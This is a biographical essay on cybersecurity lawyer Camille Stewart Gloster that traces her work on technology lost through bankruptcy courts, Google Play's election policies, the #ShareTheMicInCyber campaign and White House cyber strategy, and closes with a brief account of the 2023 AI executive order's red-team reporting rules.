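# Camille Stewart Gloster: a career from cyber law and Homeland Security to Google, the White House and AI security

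## Legal training, Homeland Security and research on technology lost through the courts, to 2019

Camille Stewart Gloster is an American lawyer and cybersecurity strategist. From August 2022 to April 2024 she was the first Deputy National Cyber Director for Technology and Ecosystem Security, in the White House office that coordinates US cybersecurity policy. She finished law school in 2011 and joined Cyveillance, a security firm in Virginia. In 2012 she opened a small legal consultancy, MarqueLaw, and in 2015 she moved to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). By 2018 she was a cyber risk manager at the consultancy Deloitte. She worked at Google from 2019 until she took the White House post, and since leaving government she has run an advisory firm, CAS Strategies. The dates come mainly from *Pursuing Purpose*, a profile in American University's alumni magazine, and from the government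 technology news site MeriTalk. Until about 2022 she published as Camille Stewart.

### Law school, Cyveillance and MarqueLaw

Stewart Gloster earned a Bachelor of Science from Miami University in Ohio. A technology case in an antitrust course there in 2006 strengthened her wish to go to law school. She knew of no classes in cyber law at the time and had to work out her own route. She chose American University's Washington College of Law partly for its Glushko-Samuelson Intellectual Property Law Clinic, where students do actual legal work, and joined the clinic in 2010. That year she also became a legal fellow on Capitol Hill, where she worked on policy, including the Affordable Care Act, for Representatives Marcia Fudge and Emanuel Cleaver.

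Cyveillance recruited her when she graduated. The firm, now ZeroFox, sold threat intelligence, searching public sources for signs of danger to its clients. She started on its online intellectual property service and moved from there into cybersecurity law. The two subjects overlap, since a website that copies a bank's trademark infringes the mark and may also be collecting customers' passwords. MarqueLaw covered the same areas of law for much smaller clients, small businesses without access to legal expertise, many of them owned by women. It helped them organize their intellectual property and set up privacy and security policies.

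### Homeland Security, from 2015

DHS's duties include protecting civilian networks and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and communications whose failure would harm the whole country. During the Obama administration, Stewart Gloster joined its new Office of Cyber, Infrastructure, Risk, and Resilience Policy, which she helped set up. As its name indicates, the office combined cybersecurity policy with policy on infrastructure and recovery from damage.

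Sources differ on her title. MeriTalk gives it as "senior policy advisor for international cyber and critical infrastructure", while her author note in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy* gives Senior Policy Advisor for Cyber, Infrastructure, and Resilience Policy. The second fits the name of the office and is probably the official form.

In her own biography, Camille Stewart Gloster lists the subjects of the job as cyber diplomacy, technology policy, privacy, encryption, and positioning, navigation and timing. The last covers signals such as GPS, which are used to find locations and to synchronize the clocks in phone networks and power grids. In 2016 President Obama sent her a letter recognizing her service, including her efforts to advance the cybersecurity relationship with Israel, and DHS gave her an award for exemplary service.

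The results of the work are less clear. The magazine profile mentions the letter and the award but no particular agreement with Israel. Camille Stewart's list of notable work includes Presidential Policy Directive 41, which set out how the federal government coordinates its response to a cyber incident, but does not describe her part in it. Many officials contribute to such directives, so the listing is evidence that she was involved, but not that she wrote it.

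### The bankruptcy project

In 2018, while at Deloitte, Stewart took up two outside projects because her job did not cover everything she wanted to study. One was a cybersecurity policy fellowship at the think tank New America, and she later renewed her connection with New America. The other was research for the Transformative Cyber Innovation Lab, a new unit of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that works on national security.

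At a September 2019 panel, transcribed in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Securing the Courts* (2019), Samantha Ravich, who chaired the lab, explained how the research began. It had come up in a conversation with Michael Hsieh, the lab's executive director, that sensitive technology was being lost through American bankruptcy courts. Nobody at the lab knew how big the problem was or whether anyone was tracking it, so they brought in Stewart to find out. Her law journal article went online in the summer of 2019.

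An American start-up that runs out of money can file for bankruptcy and sell what it has made, and its founders can begin again. Stewart (2020), in *Full Court Press*, is concerned about who watches these routine bankruptcies and who buys what the start-ups sell.

A foreign rival can learn a good deal before any sale. When it files for bankruptcy, the company has to give the court schedules of its assets, debts, income and contracts, which become public unless someone obtains protection for them. Creditors can then question the company about its property. In a Chapter 11 case, where the company tries to reorganize, a committee of creditors may investigate how the business operates. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells the property, and prospective buyers may look over patents, schematics and trade secrets first. Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer who worked with Stewart on the project,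 pointed out at the panel that anyone can read a patent, but whoever buys the assets also gets the unpublished know-how behind it.

The judge may not see any of this. Federal law bars bankruptcy judges from creditors' meetings, and they see little of the negotiations before a bid. They rely on the parties to raise problems, but most parties would rather not, because the company and its buyer want to close the deal and the creditors want as much money as possible, soon. A losing American bidder might welcome a national security review but would probably lack standing, the legal right to be heard on the matter.

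Export controls are also an unreliable warning. Companies classify their own products, and a young technology may not be on any control list yet. Even large companies misclassify products. In 2012 United Technologies acknowledged that its companies had failed to recognize that military export rules covered engine software they had supplied for a Chinese attack helicopter.

### What the foreign investment review catches

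The main government check on such sales is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Traditionally it reviewed only deals that gave a foreign buyer control. Congress widened its reach in 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), and also wrote into law that the committee can review sales in bankruptcy. The Treasury followed with a pilot program, in force from November 10, 2018, that required filings for certain foreign investments in 27 industries, identified by their codes in the North American Industry Classification System.

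Stewart thought this was still not enough. The Treasury had issued no rules specific to bankruptcy. Companies that failed to file had little to fear, because enforcement was rare and the government had no formal process for finding deals it should have reviewed. Even if the government reverses a sale after a late review, the buyer has already seen the technology.

Her main example is ATopTech, whose case went through the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware in 2017. The buyer was Avatar Integrated Systems, whose chairman was a Chinese steel magnate. His Hong Kong company was Avatar's major shareholder. Synopsys, a competitor and creditor of ATopTech, demanded information, citing CFIUS concerns, though as a rival it also had commercial reasons to slow the sale. At Avatar's request, the court issued a protective order that stopped the demands, and it approved the sale on May 22.

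This is a weaker example than Stewart makes it sound. In the article's main text she writes that ATopTech made high-end microchips capable of powering weapons systems, and that the sale went through without a CFIUS review. But in her footnotes she calls the firm a "microchip design software company" and concedes that CFIUS eventually reviewed and approved the transaction. At the 2019 panel she again described a powerful new chip that could end up in weaponry, and did not mention the approval. The case shows that a court can approve a sale before CFIUS has reviewed it. It is not an example of technology lost for lack of a review, because CFIUS approved the sale.

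Her account of A123 Systems, a battery maker that had received significant government funds, has a similar weakness. In 2012 the company planned to sell an 80 percent stake to Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts group, for $465 million. Wanxiang backed out after members of Congress objected and it became clear that the deal would need a CFIUS filing. A123 then went bankrupt, Wanxiang beat an American bidder at the auction, and CFIUS approved the purchase in January 2013. Stewart suggests that Wanxiang expected the purchase to be easier through bankruptcy. Her evidence is speculation by unnamed experts at a private round table, and CFIUS reviewed the deal anyway.

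The process worked as Stewart would like in the case of Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company. A Hong Kong firm withdrew from a joint bid for the company when CFIUS approval began to look unlikely. Her cases are informative, but there are only a handful, and she does not count the sensitive technologies that have left the country through the courts. The lab's original question about the size of the problem therefore remained unanswered.

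### Her remedies, and the objections

Most of Stewart's proposals use powers that judges already have. A judge can examine sensitive evidence in private (in camera review) without waiting for a party to ask. A judge can also issue protective orders, demand proof that a deal has been through CFIUS or export review, and refuse or modify a sale. To identify relevant cases, she suggested comparing the industry codes that often appear in bankruptcy filings with the Treasury's list of 27. At the panel, she said the CFIUS short-form filing had a cycle of about 45 days, so a judge could tell the parties to come back in 50 with proof of review.

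She cited the bankruptcy of the American arm of Takata, the Japanese airbag maker, as a model. In that case, the court, the parties and CFIUS worked out a plan to settle objections to a sale to a Chinese-owned company in Michigan.

Other proposals would need new rules or new tools. Stewart wanted a secrecy order for sensitive technology during a case, loosely based on the orders that restrict publication of some patent applications. She wanted federal agencies to consider clauses that restrict the transfer of a contract to a new owner, throughout their supply chains. She also proposed a database that would use machine learning to compare the technology in a case with the government's criteria for sensitive emerging technology. Ravich said the lab was working on a prototype that would show the judge a green, yellow or red light, with red meaning the case should go straight to CFIUS.

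An audience member at the panel objected that a bankruptcy judge has no power to excuse a buyer from regulatory review, and asked whether FIRRMA had already solved the problem, since the ATopTech and Molycorp bankruptcies both came before the new law. (Molycorp owned the only rare earth mine in the country.) Cinelli answered that it depended on regulations still to come, but she also said that CFIUS had believed it had jurisdiction over bankruptcy sales even before the law. If so, the main problem was that the committee often did not hear about sales it had the power to act on. That supports training judges more than it supports giving them new powers.

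The industry codes were a weak point. Cinelli noted that the 27 industries included ball bearings and biotechnology research, so a match would often mean little. Stewart herself called the codes out of date for emerging technology, and gave the dating app Grindr as an example of a business whose sensitivity a judge could easily miss. A Chinese company had bought Grindr, and the sale was undone about two years later because of what the app's data could reveal about people.

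Stewart says less about the drawbacks. She asserts, with little argument, that the risk of exposing sensitive data outweighs the interest in an open trial. A failing company also may not be able to wait 50 days.

### Training the judges, and what changed later

Stewart wanted a course to teach judges enough to ask questions and know whom to call, though she did not expect it to make them national security experts. In an interview for the Washington Examiner's *China exploiting holes in US bankruptcy system to acquire national security technology*, she said that the judiciary "traditionally has not felt like part of the national security apparatus". Continuing education is largely voluntary for bankruptcy judges, so any course would have to attract them.

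The partner was George Mason University in Virginia. Jamil Jaffer, who founded the National Security Institute there, told the 2019 panel that a donor had just agreed to fund a pilot. It would begin with Delaware and New York and go nationwide if judges found it useful. The institute's *Bankrupting Our National Security* (2020) includes the program of a workshop held on February 21, 2020. Jaffer lectured on the threats and another lawyer on investment law. Stewart and Cinelli then ran a 90-minute practical session, with Stewart's article and the Global Crossing decision among the readings. American University's magazine later described Stewart's research as "still foundational" to the training of bankruptcy judges, a generous description in a profile of a graduate. The workshop program shows that the article became teaching material, but not how many judges took part or whether any of them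 handled a case differently afterward.

In 2020 Stewart and Cinelli tried unsuccessfully to change the court rules. They asked the federal judiciary's bankruptcy rules committee to require industry codes and export classifications in filings, give judges guidance on in camera review, and make more use of protective orders for sensitive technology. The committee's business subcommittee recommended no action, according to the Advisory Committee on Bankruptcy Rules' *Discussion Agenda* (2020) for September 22. The item was on the consent list, where recommendations passed by acclamation unless a member objected. The minutes of the subcommittee's report, in the Advisory Committee's *Meeting of Sept. 22, 2020* (2020), cover only a different proposal, so it seems that nobody asked for a debate.

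In May 2020 the Treasury proposed to make export control requirements, rather than industry codes, the trigger for compulsory filings, as Daly (2020) reported in *Treasury Proposes Revisions to CFIUS Rules for Mandatory Filings*. Boylan and Holzer (2020) explained in *Export Controls Claim Spotlight CFIUS* that the codes had proved vague and open to interpretation. Stewart and Cinelli had expected the change, which is one reason their submission also asked for export classifications. But the 2019 article's simplest advice, to check the codes against the list, was obsolete within about two years.

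Her complaint about weak enforcement has held up better. In 2020 the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American supplier of video equipment to military and infrastructure customers. Neither company notified CFIUS, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Unsheathing Its Sword CFIUS Seeks Judicial Enforcement* (2026). President Trump ordered Suirui to sell in July 2025, and in February 2026 the government sued to enforce the order, the first such lawsuit according to the title of the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). The court has since ordered the appointment of a receiver to run the business until the sale, the law firm Freshfields reports. The government now pursues deals that nobody reported to it, but it took about five years to issue the order in this case, and the buyer owned the technology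 throughout.

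## Google, election security and #ShareTheMicInCyber, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 Stewart left Deloitte for Google, where she worked on security policy for the Android operating system and the Google Play app store. Her early title was Senior Global Policy Advisor, according to *Camille Stewart*, a profile by WCAPS, an organization for women of color in peace and security. By mid-2020 she was head of security policy and election integrity for both products. The job also covered privacy and disinformation, Google's vice president for security wrote in *Celebrating the influence and contributions of Black+ Security & Privacy Googlers* (Hansen, 2021).

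### What an app store can do about an election

An app store controls which apps people can easily install, but it does not run those apps or edit what their users post. Google (2021) explained its procedure in a letter to Representative Ken Buck and Senator Mike Lee, both Republicans. Software and human reviewers check every new app and update against published rules, and Google can reject an app before anyone downloads it. If a problem appears later, Google can give the developer a deadline to fix it, make the app harder to find, or remove the app from the store. A suspension counts as a strike against the developer, and Google can close the account after repeated strikes.

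Google added several rules before the 2020 presidential election. From November 2019, apps that relayed official government information had to name the source and state any connection to the government. In April 2020, Google (2020) told developers about a new policy on apps that create or spread altered media. News apps had to meet new transparency standards covering their ownership and the sources of their content. Google's policy on misleading claims also covered false information about voting, such as a wrong polling place address.

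Google presented these rules together in August 2020, in a statement titled *Google Play is helping to safeguard elections*, where it said it had removed "thousands of apps". That count covered deceptive apps of many kinds, and Google did not say how many were related to voting. The news agency story in OrissaPOST, *Google removes thousands of apps for spreading fake poll info* (2020), quoted Stewart as the company's spokesperson, but its headline wrongly applied the whole count to apps spreading false election information.

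Google's *Stalkerware* (2020), a notice covering several policy changes, included a rule that let the company act on apps without judging their political claims. The rule took effect on October 21, 2020, less than two weeks before the vote. It barred developers from concealing an app's owner or main purpose, and from working with other apps, sites or accounts to hide such facts when the content concerned politics. If a group in one country published an app that looked like the work of a voters' association in another, Google would not have to decide whether the app's content was true. It would only have to establish who was behind the app, although a careful operator would make that difficult.

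In her biography, *Camille Stewart Gloster*, she writes that she designed and implemented global election integrity programs and policies for the platform. She does not name specific rules, and Google's notices are unsigned. She spoke for the policy in the August 2020 statement, which is consistent with the biography but does not show how much of the policy was her work.

### Parler and the Russian voting app

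Google used a more general rule against Parler, a social network popular with conservatives and the far right, which requires any app that carries users' posts to have a working system for moderating them. Days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Google suspended Parler from its app store for not doing enough to remove posts inciting violence, according to Axios' *Google suspends Parler from app store after deadly Capitol violence* (2021).

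Buck and Lee questioned whether the process had been fair and whether Google had coordinated with Apple and Amazon. Google denied any coordination and said Parler could return once it moderated its content. It also said it had warned or removed nearly 1,500 apps under the same policy in the past year, which supports its claim that it did not invent the rule for Parler. But Google did not say how many of those apps were political, or how many it removed rather than warned, so the figure cannot show that it treated similar apps alike.

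Published rules helped less in Russia. In September 2021, as voting for parliament began, Google and Apple removed an app made by supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexey Navalny, which recommended the candidates with the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russian officials had threatened to imprison Google's local employees, according to a person close to the company quoted in *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021). The app stayed visible to users in other countries. An app store's power to block deceptive apps also lets it block opposition apps, and a government with power over the store's staff may be able to force it to do so.

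Neither Google's letter nor Meyer's report mentions Stewart, and there is no reason to assume that she made either decision.

### Product security strategy, from 2021

Google promoted Stewart to global head of product security strategy in 2021. According to Hansen, she had already been leading a project to set the company's overall security and privacy aims.

At a large technology company, a central security team can build tools once and apply the same standard everywhere, but it knows less about each product than the engineers who make it. Google has central teams that supply common tools and "federated" specialist teams that work inside the product groups, according to Phil Venables, then the security chief of Google Cloud, in SiliconANGLE's *Secure by design, secure by default* (2023).

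Stewart's job was to connect the two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q&A*. In her biography, she describes it as setting security and privacy priorities across the business units of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to improve their "risk maturity", or how consistently they find and deal with risks. Such priorities determine which weaknesses the units, each with its own products to ship, should work on first.

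Stewart Gloster, when asked about the worst part of the job, mentioned incidents such as log4j, which made security teams miss their holidays. Log4j is a free logging component used in many products, and a serious flaw in it became public in December 2021. A company that uses log4j has to find every product containing it and get each team to update it, which is difficult without someone working across the product groups.

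There is little public evidence of what she achieved in this post, which she held for about a year before moving to the White House. The descriptions come from her own biography and from short profiles, and none mentions a product that became safer or a priority that changed.

### How #ShareTheMicInCyber worked

Stewart's best-known project of these years, #ShareTheMicInCyber, was outside her Google job. In June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, Black women took over the Instagram accounts of prominent white women for a day in a campaign called #ShareTheMicNow. Stewart suggested on Twitter that cybersecurity and national security should do something similar. Lauren Zabierek, who ran the Cyber Project at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, replied that she'd had the same idea. The two did not follow each other at the time, according to the Belfer Center's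 *#ShareTheMic in Cyber*. Stewart became a nonresident fellow of the Cyber Project that year.

They recruited well-known people in the field as "allies" and paired each with a Black practitioner, who used the ally's Twitter or LinkedIn account for a day. More than 40 pairs took part in the first event, on June 26, 2020. The allies included Sue Gordon, a former senior US intelligence official, and Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Jen Easterly, the director of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, joined in a later round.

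The campaign was aimed at people who already worked in security. Most diversity programs in the field try to bring in beginners, but Stewart thought this would fail if beginners saw nobody like themselves in senior jobs. She said in the Harvard Gazette's *Hidden figures* (2021) that people in cybersecurity need a public profile to rise. The campaign directly answered conference organizers who, she said, often claimed not to know any speakers of color.

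The organizers' figures for its reach grew quickly, but they measure different things:

| Period | Organizers' figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1.5 million Twitter users | An estimate from the follower counts of those taking part |
| October 2020 | Over 14 million impressions; almost 7,000 people engaged | Appearances of posts on Twitter; people who responded in some way |
| 2020 to August 2022 | Over 100 million impressions; over 300 participants | Four campaigns together |

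An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person can account for dozens. Follower counts include people who never saw the posts, and they count a person twice if he or she follows two allies. The October figure of almost 7,000 people is much smaller but probably a better guide to how many paid attention.

A partner organization, Women in Security and Privacy, raised over $30,000 for practitioners' training and certificates after the first event and over $60,000 around the second, enough to cover every request. Stewart and Zabierek wrote in CyberScoop's *Taking steps to break down systemic racism in cybersecurity* that some practitioners were also invited to meetings and advisory boards. They did not report how many found a better job, which would have been the most useful measure for a campaign about careers.

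### From campaign to fellowship

In August 2022 New America, where Stewart had been a fellow, turned the campaign into a yearlong fellowship program. Each fellow would get a $20,000 stipend, mentoring and help with publication, according to New America's *Passing the Mic* (2022). Some would write a research paper, and others would build something, such as an assessment tool or a new organization.

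New America (2022) announced in November that almost 80 people had applied for the first class and seven had got places. One planned to study how cybercrime and information operations affect Black communities, and another planned to study how the spyware industry affects civil society. Other projects, such as one on privacy lawsuits, had no particular connection with race. The funders included Google, Twitter and Newmark's foundation. Stewart Gloster returned as an adviser in April 2024. A third class, with eight members, began in January 2025, and several of them chose AI topics, including the AI supply chain and the use of AI in cybercrime.

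### The argument from security

Stewart explained the reasoning behind the campaign in *Systemic Racism Is a Cybersecurity Threat*, a 2020 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. She argued that attackers exploit weaknesses in a society as well as in its software, so defenders who do not understand the society will miss some threats.

Her clearest example is disinformation. In an interview for Dark Reading's *Q&A*, she pointed out that Russia had targeted African Americans in particular during the 2016 election. Some of the material encouraged Black voters to feel that voting was pointless, and the same grievances could be used to set other Americans against each other. She also noted that many immigrant communities rely on encrypted services such as WhatsApp, where false stories spread differently than on public platforms. A team that has never relied on these services may look for those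 stories in the wrong place.

Her other main example is a cyberattack that cuts off power or water. A poorer district may lack the generators and quick emergency service that a wealthy suburb has, so an outage will do much more harm there if the utility plans its recovery around the suburb. She concludes that security teams should include people who know how different communities live.

The essay is much weaker where Stewart calls the lack of consistent American investment in digital infrastructure in Africa and the Caribbean "at its core a race-based decision". She gives no evidence for this and does not consider other explanations, such as cost or a preference for spending elsewhere.

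### Does a diverse workforce improve security?

The claim that employers should not overlook qualified people because of their race is about fairness, and it would hold even if diverse teams were no better at stopping attacks. The separate claim that diverse teams provide better security is factual and needs evidence.

When the Harvard Gazette asked for reasons "aside from basic fairness", Stewart cited a Harvard Business Review study, which she did not identify, and said that diverse companies had better results and more innovative ideas. But profits don't measure security, and successful companies may also find it easier to recruit widely, in which case the success would come first. Google was more confident, writing in *Today, we #ShareTheMicInCyber*, "We know diverse security teams are more innovative", and adding that such teams defend better against threats. It gave no data, and it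 was promoting its own employee's campaign.

The examples in Stewart's essay are better evidence, though only for part of the claim. They show that attacks and outages affect groups differently and that a planner can overlook this, but not that changing who is on the team is the best remedy. A utility could survey its customers, and a software company could test a product with the people who will use it. Stewart accepts that an outside consultant can help with such testing, but thinks a diverse team is the best solution. She has a point, since a colleague can raise a problem before anyone thinks to commission a test. Still, race is only a rough guide to what someone knows. An analyst who speaks the users' language may be more useful against false stories on WhatsApp than one who shares their skin color.

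A proper test would compare how many threats teams with similar skills and budgets missed, or how quickly they responded. None of these sources includes such a test. The argument is plausible for disinformation, product design and emergency planning, where knowledge of people matters most, but much less convincing for work such as patching servers.

The size of the gap is also less clear than the campaign suggested. Hansen wrote that Black Americans made up less than 12 percent of information security analysts in the United States. If the figure was close to 12 percent, it was not far below their share of the population, about 13 percent. Zabierek mainly criticized the shortage of Black people in leadership, which may well be more severe, but she gave no numbers for it.

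### The case against, and federal policy since 2025

Stewart's essay drew political criticism when she joined the White House, where she would work on the national cyber workforce strategy. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site, quoted the essay alongside her tweets in *Biden's Cybersecurity Czar Says 'Systemic Racism' Is Major Threat to US Security* and accused her of portraying the United States as intrinsically racist.

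The broader case against diversity programs became federal policy in January 2025, when President Trump signed two executive orders. One ended diversity offices and programs in the federal government. The other revoked a 1965 order on affirmative action by federal contractors, and required contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no diversity programs that broke anti-discrimination law. The reasoning was partly that treating people differently by race is unfair and often illegal, whichever group benefits. It was also that employers who give less weight to merit will hire less capable people for important jobs, which puts safety at risk. The second order contained no evidence from cybersecurity for this safety argument, which is at least as untested as Stewart's.

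She responds to the point about merit by saying that the usual hiring process does not reliably reward merit either. If a manager sends a vacancy to "everyone I know" and they are all white, good candidates never hear about it. Publicity brings in more candidates without lowering the standard for the job. She also put the number of unfilled cybersecurity jobs at 500,000 in 2021, which makes it harder to argue that a new recruit must displace someone else.

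This is a good defense of outreach such as the 2022 fellowship, which invited any cybersecurity professional to apply and encouraged people from underrepresented groups to do so. It is weaker for some of her other proposals. In the Dark Reading interview, she said companies should give their leaders incentives to meet targets for hiring women and people of color, and investors should ask for representative staff at every level. The critics object to considering race when choosing between candidates, and a manager whose bonus depends on such a target has a reason to do that.

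## Deputy National Cyber Director at the White House, 2022 to 2024

On July 25, 2022, the White House announced that Stewart Gloster would leave Google to become Deputy National Cyber Director for Technology and Ecosystem Security. She started on August 1 and left on April 9, 2024. Some summaries of her career wrongly give 2023 as the end date. When she started, the post was new and the office was less than two years old.

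### The office and the post

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in January 2021, after expert commissions in 2008, 2016 and 2020 recommended stronger central leadership. This history appears in *Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

The director advises the president, coordinates the national strategy and reviews what other agencies plan to spend on cybersecurity. The director can tell an agency head whether a budget fits the strategy, but cannot change the budget, order the agency to act or regulate a company, so ONCD depends on persuasion and the president's support. It coordinates the strategy under the oversight of the National Security Council staff. If agencies disagree, ONCD can take the dispute to more senior officials in the departments concerned.

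Stewart Gloster worked under three leaders of the office in about 20 months. Chris Inglis, the first director, resigned in February 2023, Kemba Walden became acting director, and the Senate confirmed Harry Coker as director in December.

Her post covered technology security and the cyber workforce, including how security workers are educated, hired and trained. In the White House announcement, Inglis mentioned the resilience of the software and hardware supply chain, a more diverse workforce and better cyber education. At a conference in late 2022, Stewart Gloster said the technology half of her job included privacy, human rights, quantum computing and blockchains, according to DFRLab's *The White House’s new deputy cyber director*.

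The two halves of the job belong together, since a safer programming language is not much use without programmers who know it. But the job covered a lot for a deputy in an office that could not give orders.

### Making software companies responsible

A software company can usually write into its contracts that it is not responsible for damage caused by flaws in its product. If criminals use a flaw in a hospital's billing software to steal patient records, the hospital and its patients bear most of the losses, so the software company has less reason to pay for careful testing.

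The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), published in March, proposed to change this. The administration wanted Congress to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability, and to set higher standards of care for software in some high-risk uses. Because even a careful company cannot prevent every flaw, a "safe harbor" would protect companies from lawsuits if they followed good development practices. The starting point for the safe harbor would be existing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

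Developers of open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and change, would not be liable when a company built their code into a commercial product. In a case like log4j, companies that sold products containing the flawed component could have faced claims, but the volunteers who maintained it would not have.

The proposal makes economic sense, because the company that wrote the code can fix a flaw once for all its customers. But it is hard to decide how much care is enough. A vague standard will leave courts to work that out after each breach, while companies given a detailed checklist may complete the paperwork without writing safer code.

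It also needed a new law. SecurityWeek's *White House Cybersecurity Strategy Stresses Software Safety* predicted resistance from businesses and congressional Republicans. In March 2024, ONCD was still discussing the legal questions with professors and think tank experts at a symposium. Stewart Gloster left two weeks later, and Congress passed no such law before President Biden's term ended.

Other parts of the strategy could go ahead without Congress. The administration planned to use the government's buying power to demand better security from its suppliers. It also wanted to expand the use of minimum security requirements in critical infrastructure, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

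### The auditors' criticism

In July 2023 the White House published a plan with 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a completion date. ONCD staff told auditors that agencies had finished 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of that fiscal year.

GAO reported on February 1, 2024, that the strategy and plan fully met four of its six tests for a national strategy. They fell short on the other two because they lacked outcome measures and cost estimates. Counting finished tasks does not show whether the strategy is working, because an agency can publish a document on schedule without improving security. GAO suggested using figures the government already had, such as the Treasury's data on ransomware incidents, which put their total value at about $886 million in 2021.

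ONCD agreed to look for initiatives whose outcomes it could measure, but replied that good measures did not yet exist anywhere in cybersecurity. It said GAO's examples measured work done rather than outcomes, and called measuring outcomes an open research problem. It rejected the recommendation on costs because budget rules restrict what agencies may disclose about future spending. ONCD persuaded GAO to drop a third recommendation, on how agencies would coordinate.

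ONCD had a point about some of GAO's examples. Counting threat alerts, for instance, measures activity rather than outcomes. Ransomware totals are closer to an outcome measure, although they can rise just because more victims report attacks. But even an imperfect figure, collected the same way each year, would have been more informative than the share of initiatives finished on time.

GAO lists both recommendations as open. In August 2025, ONCD officials said they expected to deal with outcome measures in a 2026 update to the implementation plan.

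### The workforce strategy

The Office of the National Cyber Director published its *National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy*, signed by Walden, on July 31, 2023. The strategy used an industry estimate that the United States was short 411,000 cybersecurity workers in 2022, up 9 percent in a year. The estimated worldwide shortage was 3.4 million.

Other figures for the United States were much higher. Stewart Gloster had spoken of nearly 700,000 open jobs in late 2022, and the R Street Institute's *The White House's Strategy to Address Cyber Workforce and Education* cited figures of over 750,000. Some difference is to be expected between an estimate of how many workers employers need and a count of vacancies. Still, a range this wide makes it hard to tell how much training would be enough.

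Jobs may also stay vacant because employers who demand a four-year degree for junior posts turn away capable people. ONCD therefore promoted skills-based hiring, in which employers test what applicants can do and give less weight to their degrees. It also wanted to teach basic digital skills to everyone, improve cyber education and make federal security jobs easier to enter.

Greater diversity was one of the strategy's three guiding principles, in line with the argument Stewart Gloster had made since 2020. Women made up 49 percent of the national workforce but 26 percent of the cyber workforce. Black Americans made up 12 percent of all workers and 8 percent of those in technology occupations. ONCD used technology jobs for this comparison because it lacked detailed data on cybersecurity.

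The strategy came with commitments from agencies, companies and nonprofits, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the workforce set out. They varied enormously in size:

| Organization | Commitment | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Awards to seven institutions to prepare people for government security jobs | Over $24 million over four years |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Two-year apprenticeships for veterans | About five people in the first group |
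| SANS Institute, a training provider | Training and certificates for career changers | Over $9.2 million for more than 500 people |
| Society for Human Resource Management | Free cyber training for people who work in hiring | At least 15,000 trainees, projected to lead to as many as 75,000 hires |
| Accenture and Immersive Labs | Free training linked to hiring | One million entry-level jobs in a decade |

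The largest numbers are targets, and most come from outside the government. Some of the federal money was also not specific to cybersecurity. The Department of Labor's $65 million for apprenticeships went to 45 states and territories, but only seven had named cybersecurity as a target industry.

When Stewart Gloster left, ONCD had still not published an implementation plan for the workforce strategy, MeriTalk reported. The office had issued separate guidance sheets for workers, schools, employers and government bodies. The White House published a progress report, *Initial Stages of Implementation of the National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy* (2024), in June.

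On April 29, 2024, less than three weeks after Stewart Gloster left, the administration announced that the federal government would move toward skills-based hiring for cybersecurity and technology jobs. The strategy had asked for this kind of change, though the announcement covered only the government's own jobs.

### Open-source software

The third main project was the Open-Source Software Security Initiative, which ONCD set up in 2022 after the log4j flaw. Its working group of staff from federal agencies, including DHS, NIST and the National Security Agency, tried to agree on a common policy for software that the government used widely but did not control.

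One of their main concerns was memory safety. In older languages such as C, a programming mistake can let a program read or write parts of memory it should not access, which an attacker may be able to use to steal data or take over the machine. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. The White House's *Securing the Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) included an estimate that memory errors caused 70 percent or more of the publicly disclosed flaws in leading applications.

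In August 2023, ONCD and four other agencies asked the public what the government should do and received 107 responses. Most of those who wrote about memory-safe languages preferred voluntary adoption, but several wanted mandates. They agreed that starting a new project in a safer language is much easier than rewriting an old one. Rewriting is expensive and can introduce new errors, and someone has to maintain the new version.

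ONCD published a report in February 2024 urging software makers to adopt memory-safe languages. The White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024), published in August after Stewart Gloster had left, listed 12 areas of work that agencies had finished or planned. One was a program at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to translate C code into Rust automatically. Another was a set of voluntary security principles for package repositories, the online libraries from which programmers download open-source components.

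The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also opened a channel for sharing information with the people who run such infrastructure. They used it in 2024 during the response to the compromise of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool in which someone had planted a hidden way into other people's computers. This is one of the few incidents in which the initiative's work clearly helped.

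The agencies did less about funding. Many open-source maintainers are unpaid, and better tools for finding flaws do not help much if these volunteers have no time to fix what the tools find. Several respondents wanted the United States to copy Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on important open-source projects. The 12 areas included research grants and prizes but no comparable fund.

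### The 2023 AI executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Its strictest security provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

Companies developing the largest AI models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected the models from theft. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Until Commerce set its own threshold, these requirements applied to general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level no publicly known model had reached at the time.

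The order did not require companies to pass the tests or get permission before releasing a model. It gave the government information that only the companies had, but it was much less clear what officials could do about a worrying result.

Other provisions, on ordinary cybersecurity, required agencies to assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure. DHS and the Defense Department also had to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. The order dealt mainly with models and less with the risk Stewart Gloster later warned about, AI agents that take actions in other software.

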